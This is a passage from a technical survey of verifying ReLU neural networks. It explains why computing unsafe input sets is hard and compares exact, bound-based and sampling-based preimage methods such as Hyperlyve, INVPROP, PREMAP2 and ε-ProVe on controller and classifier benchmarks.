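The number of separate pieces in the unsafe set can grow even faster with more inputs. Suppose a network with 100 neurons applies the ten-layer tent map to each of five inputs separately, and an output is unsafe if all five results are at least 1/2. The unsafe output region is convex, but the unsafe input set consists of 512⁵ separate boxes, or about 3.5 × 10¹³.

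However, an unsafe set that can't be written as a short list of convex sets can still have a short description of another kind. In the one-input example, x is unsafe exactly when the fractional part of 2ᵏ⁻¹x lies between 1/4 and 3/4. A hybrid zonotope also describes this set compactly.

### Why finding even one unsafe input is hard

Katz and colleagues showed that deciding whether a ReLU network has an unsafe input is NP-complete when linear inequalities define the input domain and the unsafe outputs. Sälzer and Lange later corrected problems in the proof. These problems mainly concerned the representation of real numbers, according to Schilling and Zimmermann's *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*.

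A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a program can check quickly. Here, an activation pattern can serve as the certificate, because once the pattern is fixed, solving a single linear program determines whether its region contains an unsafe input. The unsafe input itself is less suitable, because its coordinates are real numbers, which can have infinitely many digits.

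NP-complete problems are also at least as hard as every other problem in NP. One way to see this is to turn a logical formula into a network. Suppose that the formula consists of clauses such as "a or b or not c", all of which must be true. The network has one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, where values near 0 mean false and values near 1 mean true. For every input x, two neurons compute |x − 0.5|. For the clause above, one more neuron and the output layer compute

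1 − ReLU(1 − (a + b + (1 − c))).

An output is unsafe if every |x − 0.5| is at least 0.4 and every clause has a value of at least 0.5. The first condition restricts each input to [0, 0.1] or [0.9, 1]. A true clause then has a value of at least 0.9, because at least one of its three terms is that large. A false clause has three terms of at most 0.1, so its value is at most 0.3. The unsafe input set therefore consists of one small box for each assignment that makes the formula true. The single clause above gives seven boxes, because only one of its eight assignments makes it false.

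Deciding whether this network has an unsafe input is the same problem as deciding whether the formula can be true, and no known method does this in polynomial time. Listing the complete unsafe set is at least as hard as counting the assignments that make the formula true. The network has only one hidden layer, so the difficulty comes entirely from the number of inputs. If the number of inputs is fixed, a program can list all the regions of a one-layer network in time polynomial in n, with an exponent that grows with the number of inputs.

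Counting linear regions is hard too. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof by Stargalla and colleagues that it is #P-complete even for one hidden layer, which puts it among the hardest counting problems in the class #P. The formula for r(n, d) gives the exact number only if no hyperplanes are parallel, no more than d of them meet at one point, and no similar coincidences occur. The hard cases must therefore involve such coincidences. There is generally no quick way to find out in advance how many regions an exact analysis will have to process.

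The problem becomes undecidable if a network controls a system for an unlimited number of steps. Schilling and Zimmermann prove this with networks that have three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers. Each run of the network carries out one step of a two-counter machine, a program that can increase or decrease two counters and test them for zero. The rest of the control loop only feeds the output back in as the next input. The loop reaches a target set if and only if the program halts, and no algorithm can decide for every such program whether it halts.

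If the number of steps is fixed and the controlled system is also piecewise linear, one can chain the steps into a single deeper network and compute its unsafe set as usual. The tent-map network is a chain of this kind, and its number of unsafe intervals doubles with every step.

### How many regions programs have listed

The number of neurons poorly predicted the number of sets in the face-lattice experiments of Yang and colleagues in 2020. The largest count, 462,833 sets, came from a network with three inputs and 3,057 neurons, and took more than five and a half hours. A network with 3,822 neurons had only 236,062 sets, and two others, with 1,427 and 2,292 neurons, each had 25,312. All four networks come from unrolling a control loop over several steps.

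Three other networks had two inputs and a single hidden layer. Yang and colleagues split each network's input domain into 1,024 boxes so that several processors could share the work. This inflates the counts, because a region that spans several boxes is counted once in each. A network with a single linear region would produce 1,024 sets. One of the three networks, with 500 neurons, produced 4,339 sets, only about four per box, so it could have far fewer regions than that.

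The exact star method ran out of memory or time on image classifiers in 2019, when Tran and colleagues tested it on five networks that recognise handwritten digits from 784 pixels. They looked for the largest amount δ by which every pixel of one image could change without changing the network's answer. On the smallest network, with 140 neurons, the method proved that the answer was stable for δ = 0.0058 but ran out of memory for larger values. On the other four, with 250 to 4,000 neurons, it exceeded the one-hour limit. When there are more inputs than neurons, the one-layer bound does not rule out any patterns. As δ increases, more neurons can switch within the domain, and each of them can double the number of sets.

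Newer programs can list millions of regions, though still only for networks with few inputs. Yarbrough and colleagues' program, Hyperlyve, lists linear regions to prove that a control system is stable. It starts with the regions of the first layer and then divides each one separately using the next layer. Parallel workers never find the same region, so they don't need a shared list. Within a region of the earlier layers, the program moves from one part to the next across their shared facets, as Vincent and Schwager's RPM does.

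Yarbrough and colleagues compared it with RPM and with Relucent, the program of Gaines and Bi. The times are in seconds.

| Network | Inputs | Hidden neurons | Regions | Hyperlyve | RPM | Relucent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-Index | 1 | 640 | 236 | 4.6 | 2.7 | 105.2 |
| TaxiNet | 2 | 1,064 | 280,217 | 77.6 | over 3,600 | over 3,600 |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 | 39,835 | 8.0 | 350.2 | 1,212.3 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 128 | 734 | 4.6 | 3.8 | 36.5 |
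| Rejoin | 8 | 512 | 6,370,164 | 940.2 | over 3,600 | over 3,600 |

The paper's headline claim, a speed-up of more than 150 times, compares Hyperlyve with Relucent on the ACAS Xu network. Hyperlyve was about 44 times faster than RPM, the faster of the two competitors on that network. On the smallest problems it was slightly slower than the best competitor. Hyperlyve ran on a 64-core processor, so parallel work may explain much of its advantage. The times include listing all the regions but not intersecting them with an unsafe set, which would add at least one more test per region.

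Hyperlyve can also handle networks in which many boundaries meet at one point. RPM gave wrong results on two such networks, where many hyperplanes pass through the origin. When Hyperlyve crosses a facet, it switches every neuron of the current layer whose boundary coincides with that facet.

Gaines and Bi reached similar limits with Relucent. They listed all the regions of networks with five inputs and 64 neurons, about five million per network on average. On a house-price network with eight inputs and 128 neurons, they stopped the search after eight million regions. A one-layer network of that size can have at most 1.5 × 10¹² regions. Hyperlyve would take about seven years to list that many at the speed it achieved on the Rejoin network.

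### Facets and vertices in higher dimensions

The number of inequalities describing each polytope also affects how much computation is needed. A star for an ACAS Xu region can have up to 310 inequalities, but most of them are usually redundant. Gaines and Bi prove that the regions of a fully connected ReLU network with d inputs have at most 2d facets on average, whatever its width and depth, except in networks with coincidences in their weights. With five inputs, the average is at most ten, and it was 9.80 in their experiments with four layers of 16 neurons.

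Their theorem holds for faces of every dimension, so a region has at most 2ᵈ vertices on average. That is 32 for five inputs and about a million for twenty. Individual regions can have many more. A five-dimensional polytope with m facets has at most (m − 3)(m − 4) vertices, which is 42 for ten facets and 93,942 for 310. In d dimensions, the maximum grows like m to the power ⌊d/2⌋.

Storing vertices is practical for ACAS Xu but not for images. A box in 784 dimensions has 1,568 facets and 2⁷⁸⁴ vertices, about 10²³⁶, so a program that stores vertices can't store even the input domain. The star method stores inequalities, so it can at least start. Retraining on all the vertices of the unsafe pieces would also be impossible. Yarbrough and colleagues compute the vertices of every region, but they expect that linear programming will probably be a better way to find facets when there are many inputs.

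### Rounding errors

An algorithm that is exact in theory can lose regions when it runs on a computer. Hyperlyve computes the radius of the largest ball that fits inside each new region and discards the region if the radius is below a small tolerance. This removes regions without volume, which exist only because of rounding or coincidences, but it also removes real regions that are very thin, along with any unsafe inputs in them.

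Gaines and Bi slightly loosen each inequality when they test whether it is redundant, to reduce rounding errors, but some of their searches still appear to have missed a region. A network with five inputs and one layer of 16 neurons has exactly 6,885 regions unless its weights happen to satisfy an exact equation. They report an average of 6,884.87, so at least one search found fewer.

The ACAS Xu count may show a similar discrepancy. Yarbrough and colleagues do not state which network and input domain they used, but their count of 39,835 regions is close to the 39,810 sets that Yang and colleagues found for N₁,₁ on property 1. The difference of 25 could mean that the two programs gave different results for the same problem, or it could come from slightly different input bounds.

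The tent map shows that rounding can hide unsafe inputs from testing. With k = 54, half of the numbers between 1/2 and 1 are unsafe. But every number in this range that the usual 64-bit format can store is a multiple of 2⁻⁵³. Each application of T doubles this spacing, so after 53 applications the value is exactly 0 or 1, and the 54th gives 0. Every storable input in this range is therefore safe, so testing them all would find no violations.

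Exact arithmetic avoids such errors, since the stored weights are fractions that a program can process without rounding. It is slow, however, because the fractions get longer with every layer. Gokavarapu proposes to let a fast solver use rounded numbers and to check only its conclusions exactly. If a solver reports that a list of inequalities Av ≤ b has no solution, it must also supply a list of non-negative fractions y with

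yᵀA = 0 and yᵀb < 0.

This means that adding up the inequalities with the weights y gives the impossible statement that 0 is at most a negative number. For example, x ≤ 0.2 and −x ≤ −0.5 add up to 0 ≤ −0.3, so no x satisfies both.

The check is short even for large systems, because at most d + 1 of the weights need to be nonzero. Six weights are enough to prove that an ACAS Xu region with 314 inequalities and five inputs contains no unsafe input. But a proof that the unsafe set is complete needs such a certificate for every region or larger set that the program rules out, so its total length can also grow exponentially.

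These certificates assume the network is computed exactly. The network that runs in an aircraft rounds its calculations, so its output can differ slightly from the exact one. At inputs very close to the boundary of an unsafe piece, that difference can change whether the output is safe.

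## Inner and outer approximations with guarantees

When a network has too many linear regions to list, a program can still compute an outer approximation, which is guaranteed to contain every unsafe input, or an inner approximation, which is guaranteed to contain only unsafe inputs. Every input outside the outer approximation is safe, so an operator could let the network act on those inputs and switch to a backup controller for the rest.

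An inner or outer approximation alone does not show how large its error is. For example, an outer approximation that fills 10% of the domain may contain no unsafe inputs. But if an inner approximation fills 2% of the same domain, unsafe inputs must make up between 2% and 10% of it.

Many published experiments approximate the set of inputs that lead to an acceptable output, such as a particular advisory. The complement of an inner approximation of the safe inputs is an outer approximation of the unsafe inputs, but it can greatly overestimate the unsafe set even when the inner approximation covers most of the safe set. Suppose that 1% of the domain is unsafe and a program finds 95% of the safe inputs. The remaining 5.95% of the domain contains every unsafe input but is almost six times as large as the unsafe set.

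### Pulling back through relaxed neurons

The exact pull-back treats one on/off pattern at a time, whereas a relaxation covers both states of a neuron at once. In the triangle relaxation of Tran and colleagues, a new variable h replaces the output of a neuron whose input z runs from l to u. This variable can lie anywhere between ReLU(z) and the line u(z − l)/(u − l). These limits and the inequalities for the input domain and the unsafe output region define a single polytope over the inputs and all the h's. Removing the h's leaves every input for which some allowed values of the h's give an unsafe output. No unsafe input is lost, because the neurons' true outputs are always among the allowed values. But the result also includes safe inputs for which other allowed values would give an unsafe output.

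For example, let f(x) = ReLU(x) on the domain [−1, 1], and let outputs of 0.5 or more be unsafe. The upper limit on h is then (x + 1)/2. At x = 0.2 the network outputs 0.2, but the relaxation allows values up to 0.6. The upper limit is at least 0.5 whenever x ≥ 0, so the outer approximation is [0, 1], while the exact unsafe set is [0.5, 1].

### Tightening the bounds with the output constraint

The limits l and u usually come from the input domain alone, so they are loose when the domain is large. *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix and colleagues, 2023) tightens these limits by also using the fact that only inputs with unsafe outputs matter. In the example above, the first pass shows that every unsafe input has x ≥ 0. The neuron is never off for those inputs, so it needs no relaxation, and a second pass gives the exact bound x ≥ 0.5.

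Their method, INVPROP, does this for the neurons of every layer. The limits in an early layer now depend on those in later layers, so the program has to go through the network repeatedly until the limits stop improving. It then picks a direction c and looks for a lower bound on c·x over all unsafe inputs, which gives a half-space that contains them. If the unsafe outputs satisfy Hf(x) + d ≤ 0, such a bound is

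max over γ ≥ 0 of min over x in D of c·x + γ·(Hf(x) + d).

For an unsafe input, the term with γ is zero or negative, so the minimum cannot exceed c·x. Every γ ≥ 0 therefore gives a valid half-space, and the program can stop improving γ at any time without losing the guarantee. In practice, the program also relaxes the neurons in f, which lowers the bound but keeps it valid. The computation runs on a graphics processor and needs no linear-programming solver.

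In the two-input example from earlier sections, y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and outputs of 1 or more are unsafe. On the whole square, the relaxed constraint excludes no inputs. If the program first cuts the square at x₁ = 0, one pass on the left half leaves the strip from x₁ = −0.5 to 0, and each further pass halves the strip's width. The constraint excludes nothing on the right half, where all four corners are unsafe, so any convex set containing the unsafe inputs must contain the whole half. The area of the outer approximation therefore approaches 2, while the exact unsafe area is 1.25.

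Kotha and colleagues tested INVPROP on a small controller for an object with a position and a velocity. They chained ten time steps into one network and bounded the states that lead to a collision with an obstacle. INVPROP's set was 1.46 times as large as the true one and took 18 seconds. The best earlier program, ReBreach-LP, took 43 seconds, and its set was about 4,000 times too large. For a quadrotor with six state variables, INVPROP found a box with a volume of 0.0000249 in 214 seconds, compared with 0.064 in 662 seconds for ReBreach-LP. (The text calls this 257 times smaller, but the two volumes differ by a factor of about 2,570.)

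A further experiment shows how much the restriction to convex sets can loosen an outer approximation. The task was to enclose the inputs that a classifier accepts as familiar, which do not form a convex set. Mixed-integer programming took 1,562 seconds to find a convex set 1.47 times as large as the true one. INVPROP took 3.8 seconds, but its set was 4.39 times as large. When INVPROP split the domain into four quadrants and bounded each separately, the ratio fell to 1.14 and the time rose to only 12 seconds.

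Tightening the bounds at every layer takes time proportional to the square of the network's depth. For an object detector with 167,000 neurons, Kotha and colleagues therefore applied the output constraint only to the last two intermediate layers. They wanted to prove that the set of unsafe inputs was empty, not to find the set. Applying the constraint this way raised the number of proofs from 48 to 54 on 116 difficult cases.

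### Approximating from both sides

PREMAP, the program of Zhang and colleagues, computes inner and outer approximations as unions of polytopes. Suppose that an output belongs to the region of interest when g(x) ≥ 0. The program finds two affine functions with

a·x + b ≤ g(x) ≤ a′·x + b′

everywhere in the domain. The inputs with a·x + b ≥ 0 form an inner approximation, and those with a′·x + b′ ≥ 0 form an outer one. If several inequalities define the region, the program bounds each one and combines the results.

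PREMAP builds the lower function by replacing a neuron's output with αz, where α can be any number from 0 to 1. It adjusts the α's by gradient descent to get as many random sample points as possible into the inner set. It then uses the samples to estimate which part of the domain has the largest gap between the approximation and the exact set, splits that part in two and bounds each half again. The union of the inner sets from all the parts is a valid inner approximation whenever the program stops.

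In the two-input example, the best choice is α = 1 for both neurons. The lower function is then 2x₁ − 1, so the inner approximation is the strip x₁ ≥ 0.5. The upper function is x₁ + 1, which is never negative on the square. Splitting the square along the lines where the neurons switch brings the two sets together:

| Neurons split | Area of the inner set | Area of the outer set |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 4 |
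| the first | 1.125 | 2.67 |
| both | 1.25 | 1.25 |

Zhang and colleagues prove that the approximation is exact once the program has split every neuron that is on for some inputs and off for others. Splitting k such neurons can produce 2ᵏ parts, so in the worst case, computing the exact set takes as much work as listing every on/off pattern of these neurons.

PREMAP can also cut the domain at the midpoint of one input. This works well with few inputs because a single cut can fix the state of several neurons. But a box that crosses a slanted boundary between linear regions usually stays inexact, however small it is, so more cuts shrink the gap but generally never close it. With d inputs, halving the width of the boxes along such a boundary can multiply their number by 2ᵈ⁻¹, which is 16 for five inputs.

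Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues (2025) present PREMAP2, a faster version of PREMAP, in *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*. It splits the neurons whose relaxation loosens the bounds most, and it draws new samples when a part of the domain has too few. They compared it with ProbSpec, which splits only the inputs, on a network with two hidden neurons that predicts whether a person has a high income. PREMAP2 split both neurons, and its inner and outer sets coincided. ProbSpec left a gap between its sets, which put the share of men with a positive prediction between 67.8% and 68.8%.

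PREMAP2 estimated that share at 69.5%, which is above ProbSpec's upper limit. The set was exact, but the program measured its size by sampling, and the estimates varied by about 1.5 percentage points between runs. Every coverage figure from the two programs is subject to sampling error. Such errors can make the program split in the wrong place or stop too early, but they cannot put a wrong input into an inner set. Björklund and colleagues add confidence intervals for the measured volumes. With 2,000 samples per part, the 90% intervals were less than one percentage point wide for most tasks.

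A coverage of "100%" estimated from samples does not prove that a property holds. For one handwritten digit, Zhang and colleagues found two polytopes of correctly classified images that covered every sampled perturbation, while a leading verifier reached no answer in 267 seconds. A counterexample could still exist in a gap too small for the samples to hit.

### Coverage and time beside exact computation

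The clearest comparison with an exact method uses the nine vertical collision-avoidance (VCAS) networks mentioned earlier, which have 21 neurons each. The target set contains the inputs that lead to one particular advisory.

| Method | Polytopes | Time | Size relative to the exact set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact preimage | 131 | 6,363 s | 100% |
| PREMAP, inner | 15 | 10.8 s | 90.8% |
| PREMAP, outer | 1 | 1.0 s | 104.1% |
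| PREMAP2, inner | 7 | 0.8 s | 96.4% |
| PREMAP2, outer | 1 | 0.06 s | 105.8% |

The first three rows are averages from Zhang and colleagues, and the last two come from Björklund and colleagues, who used a different computer.

The exact method in this table, by Matoba and Fleuret, is a weak baseline. It took 3,175 seconds on a parking network with 20 neurons and almost exactly twice as long with 21, as expected of a program that tries all 2ⁿ on/off patterns. With three inputs, 21 neurons in one layer can create at most 1,562 linear regions, far fewer than other exact programs have listed for ACAS Xu networks in under two minutes. For networks of this size, approximation therefore saves much less time than the table suggests.

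The advantage is more convincing on larger networks. One controller, with eight inputs and two hidden layers of 256 neurons, guides an aircraft back to its leader. When PREMAP cut inputs, it needed 183 seconds and 211 polytopes to cover 75% of the states that lead to a chosen action. When splitting neurons instead, PREMAP covered nothing in ten minutes, and PREMAP2 covered 46.5% in about the same time. For this controller, cutting inputs instead of splitting neurons mattered more than the improvements in PREMAP2.

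Splitting the input domain becomes impractical for images. Björklund and colleagues placed patches of 3 × 3 to 6 × 6 pixels on pictures of traffic signs, allowed every possible colouring of the patch, and approximated the set of harmless colourings, meaning those that leave the classification unchanged. The first layer of the convolutional network has 28,800 neurons. Within ten minutes, PREMAP2 found an inner approximation covering at least 90% of the harmless colourings in 70% of cases, compared with 36% for PREMAP. Outer approximations were easier, partly because most colourings are harmless. If a set fills 95% of the domain, the whole domain is an outer approximation only about 5% too large.

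### Counting the unsafe inputs

Some uses, such as choosing the safest of several networks, need only the size of the unsafe set. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, define the violation rate as the number of unsafe inputs divided by the number of inputs in the domain. They round inputs to a grid to make them countable.

One exact algorithm uses a complete verifier to check whether a box contains an unsafe input and whether it contains a safe one. If it contains both, the algorithm cuts the box in half and repeats the checks on each half. Otherwise the whole box is safe or the whole box is unsafe. If the algorithm is stopped early, the boxes already found to be unsafe form an inner approximation of the unsafe set, and adding the undecided boxes gives an outer one.

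Marzari and colleagues prove that counting the unsafe inputs is #P-complete and say that their exact algorithm fails even on moderately large networks. Part of the difficulty is that the algorithm splits the input space into boxes. Along a slanted boundary of the unsafe set, it has to keep cutting until it reaches single grid points, whereas one polytope could follow the boundary exactly.

Their second algorithm, CountingProVe, estimates a lower bound on the rate and proceeds as follows:

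1. Sample some unsafe inputs and cut the domain at their median along one input, so that each side contains about half of them.
2. Keep one side at random and discard the other.
3. Repeat until the exact algorithm can count the unsafe inputs in the remaining box within a time limit.
4. Multiply the count by 2 for every cut, then divide it by 2^β, where β is a chosen safety margin.
5. Run steps 1 to 4 t times and report the lowest result, as a share of the domain.

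Doubling the count of a randomly chosen side gives the right total on average, wherever the cut is made. A nonnegative quantity reaches 2^β times its average with a probability of at most 2^−β, so the result of one run is too high with at most that probability. The lowest of t results is too high only if all of them are, which has a probability of at most 2^(−βt). With β = 1 and t = 10, this is less than one in a thousand. Cutting at the median keeps the results from varying wildly and the lowest one from being far too small, but the guarantee holds without it.

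Running CountingProVe on the safe inputs instead gives an upper bound on the violation rate. Marzari and colleagues report that it scales to the ACAS Xu benchmark, but it returns only a number, so it cannot identify the inputs that fail.

### Listing regions with a probabilistic guarantee

Sampling can also label whole regions. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (2023) presents ε-ProVe, which draws n random inputs from each box it examines. The user picks a confidence α and a purity R, and the number of samples must be at least

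n = log_R(1 − α^(1/m)),

where m is at least the number of boxes labelled safe and at least the number labelled unsafe. With probability α, at most a share 1 − R of each safe box is then actually unsafe. The reason is that if a larger share were unsafe, n random inputs would all be safe with a probability below Rⁿ.

For R = 99.5%, α = 99.9% and 1,000 boxes, about 2,760 samples per box are enough, regardless of how many neurons or inputs the network has. The labelled boxes also cover nearly all the safe inputs, as long as boxes of a certain minimum width can fill the regions where those inputs lie.

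This guarantee does not rule out rare failures. If one input in 100,000 is unsafe, the samples will probably all be safe, and the program could label the entire domain safe in its first step. This would not break the guarantee, which allows up to 0.5% of the inputs labeled safe to be unsafe. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take about 14 million samples per box.

Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, instead get the boxes from a random forest, a collection of randomised decision trees. Their method, RF-ProVe, trains the forest to predict which inputs have the desired output. Each split in a tree compares one input variable with a threshold, so the inputs that reach the same leaf form a box. RF-ProVe then refines these candidate boxes with new samples. The guarantees again concern how pure each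 box is and how much of the set the boxes cover together, and they hold only with high probability.

*Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) uses such lists to train a certificate, a network meant to prove that a controlled system stays safe. A verifier checks the certificate between rounds of training. The method lists regions with probabilistic coverage guarantees inside this loop so that training needs fewer rounds.

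### The guarantees side by side

The table gives each guarantee in terms of the unsafe input set. The PREMAP2 entries use the usual stopping targets of 90% coverage for inner sets and 110% for outer sets.

| Method | Unsafe inputs missed | Safe inputs included | Confidence | Network size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact reachability | none | none | certain, apart from rounding | 300 neurons with five inputs |
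| INVPROP | none | no fixed limit | certain, apart from rounding | small controllers; 167,000 neurons for proofs that the set is empty |
| PREMAP2, inner | up to 10% by volume | none | certain for the set, estimated for the 10% | convolutional networks, if few pixels vary |
| PREMAP2, outer | none | up to 10% of the unsafe volume | certain for the set, estimated for the 10% | the same |
| CountingProVe | no list, only a lower bound on the share | no list | at least 1 − 2^(−βt) | ACAS Xu |
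| ε-ProVe | up to a share 1 − R of each safe box | depends on how scattered the safe inputs are | α | limited by the number of boxes, not neurons |

One can combine the methods by having a sound verifier check each box that ε-ProVe labels safe. This would turn a statistical claim into a proof for every box that passes. Boxes that fail the check, or on which the verifier runs out of time, would go back into the outer approximation of the unsafe set.
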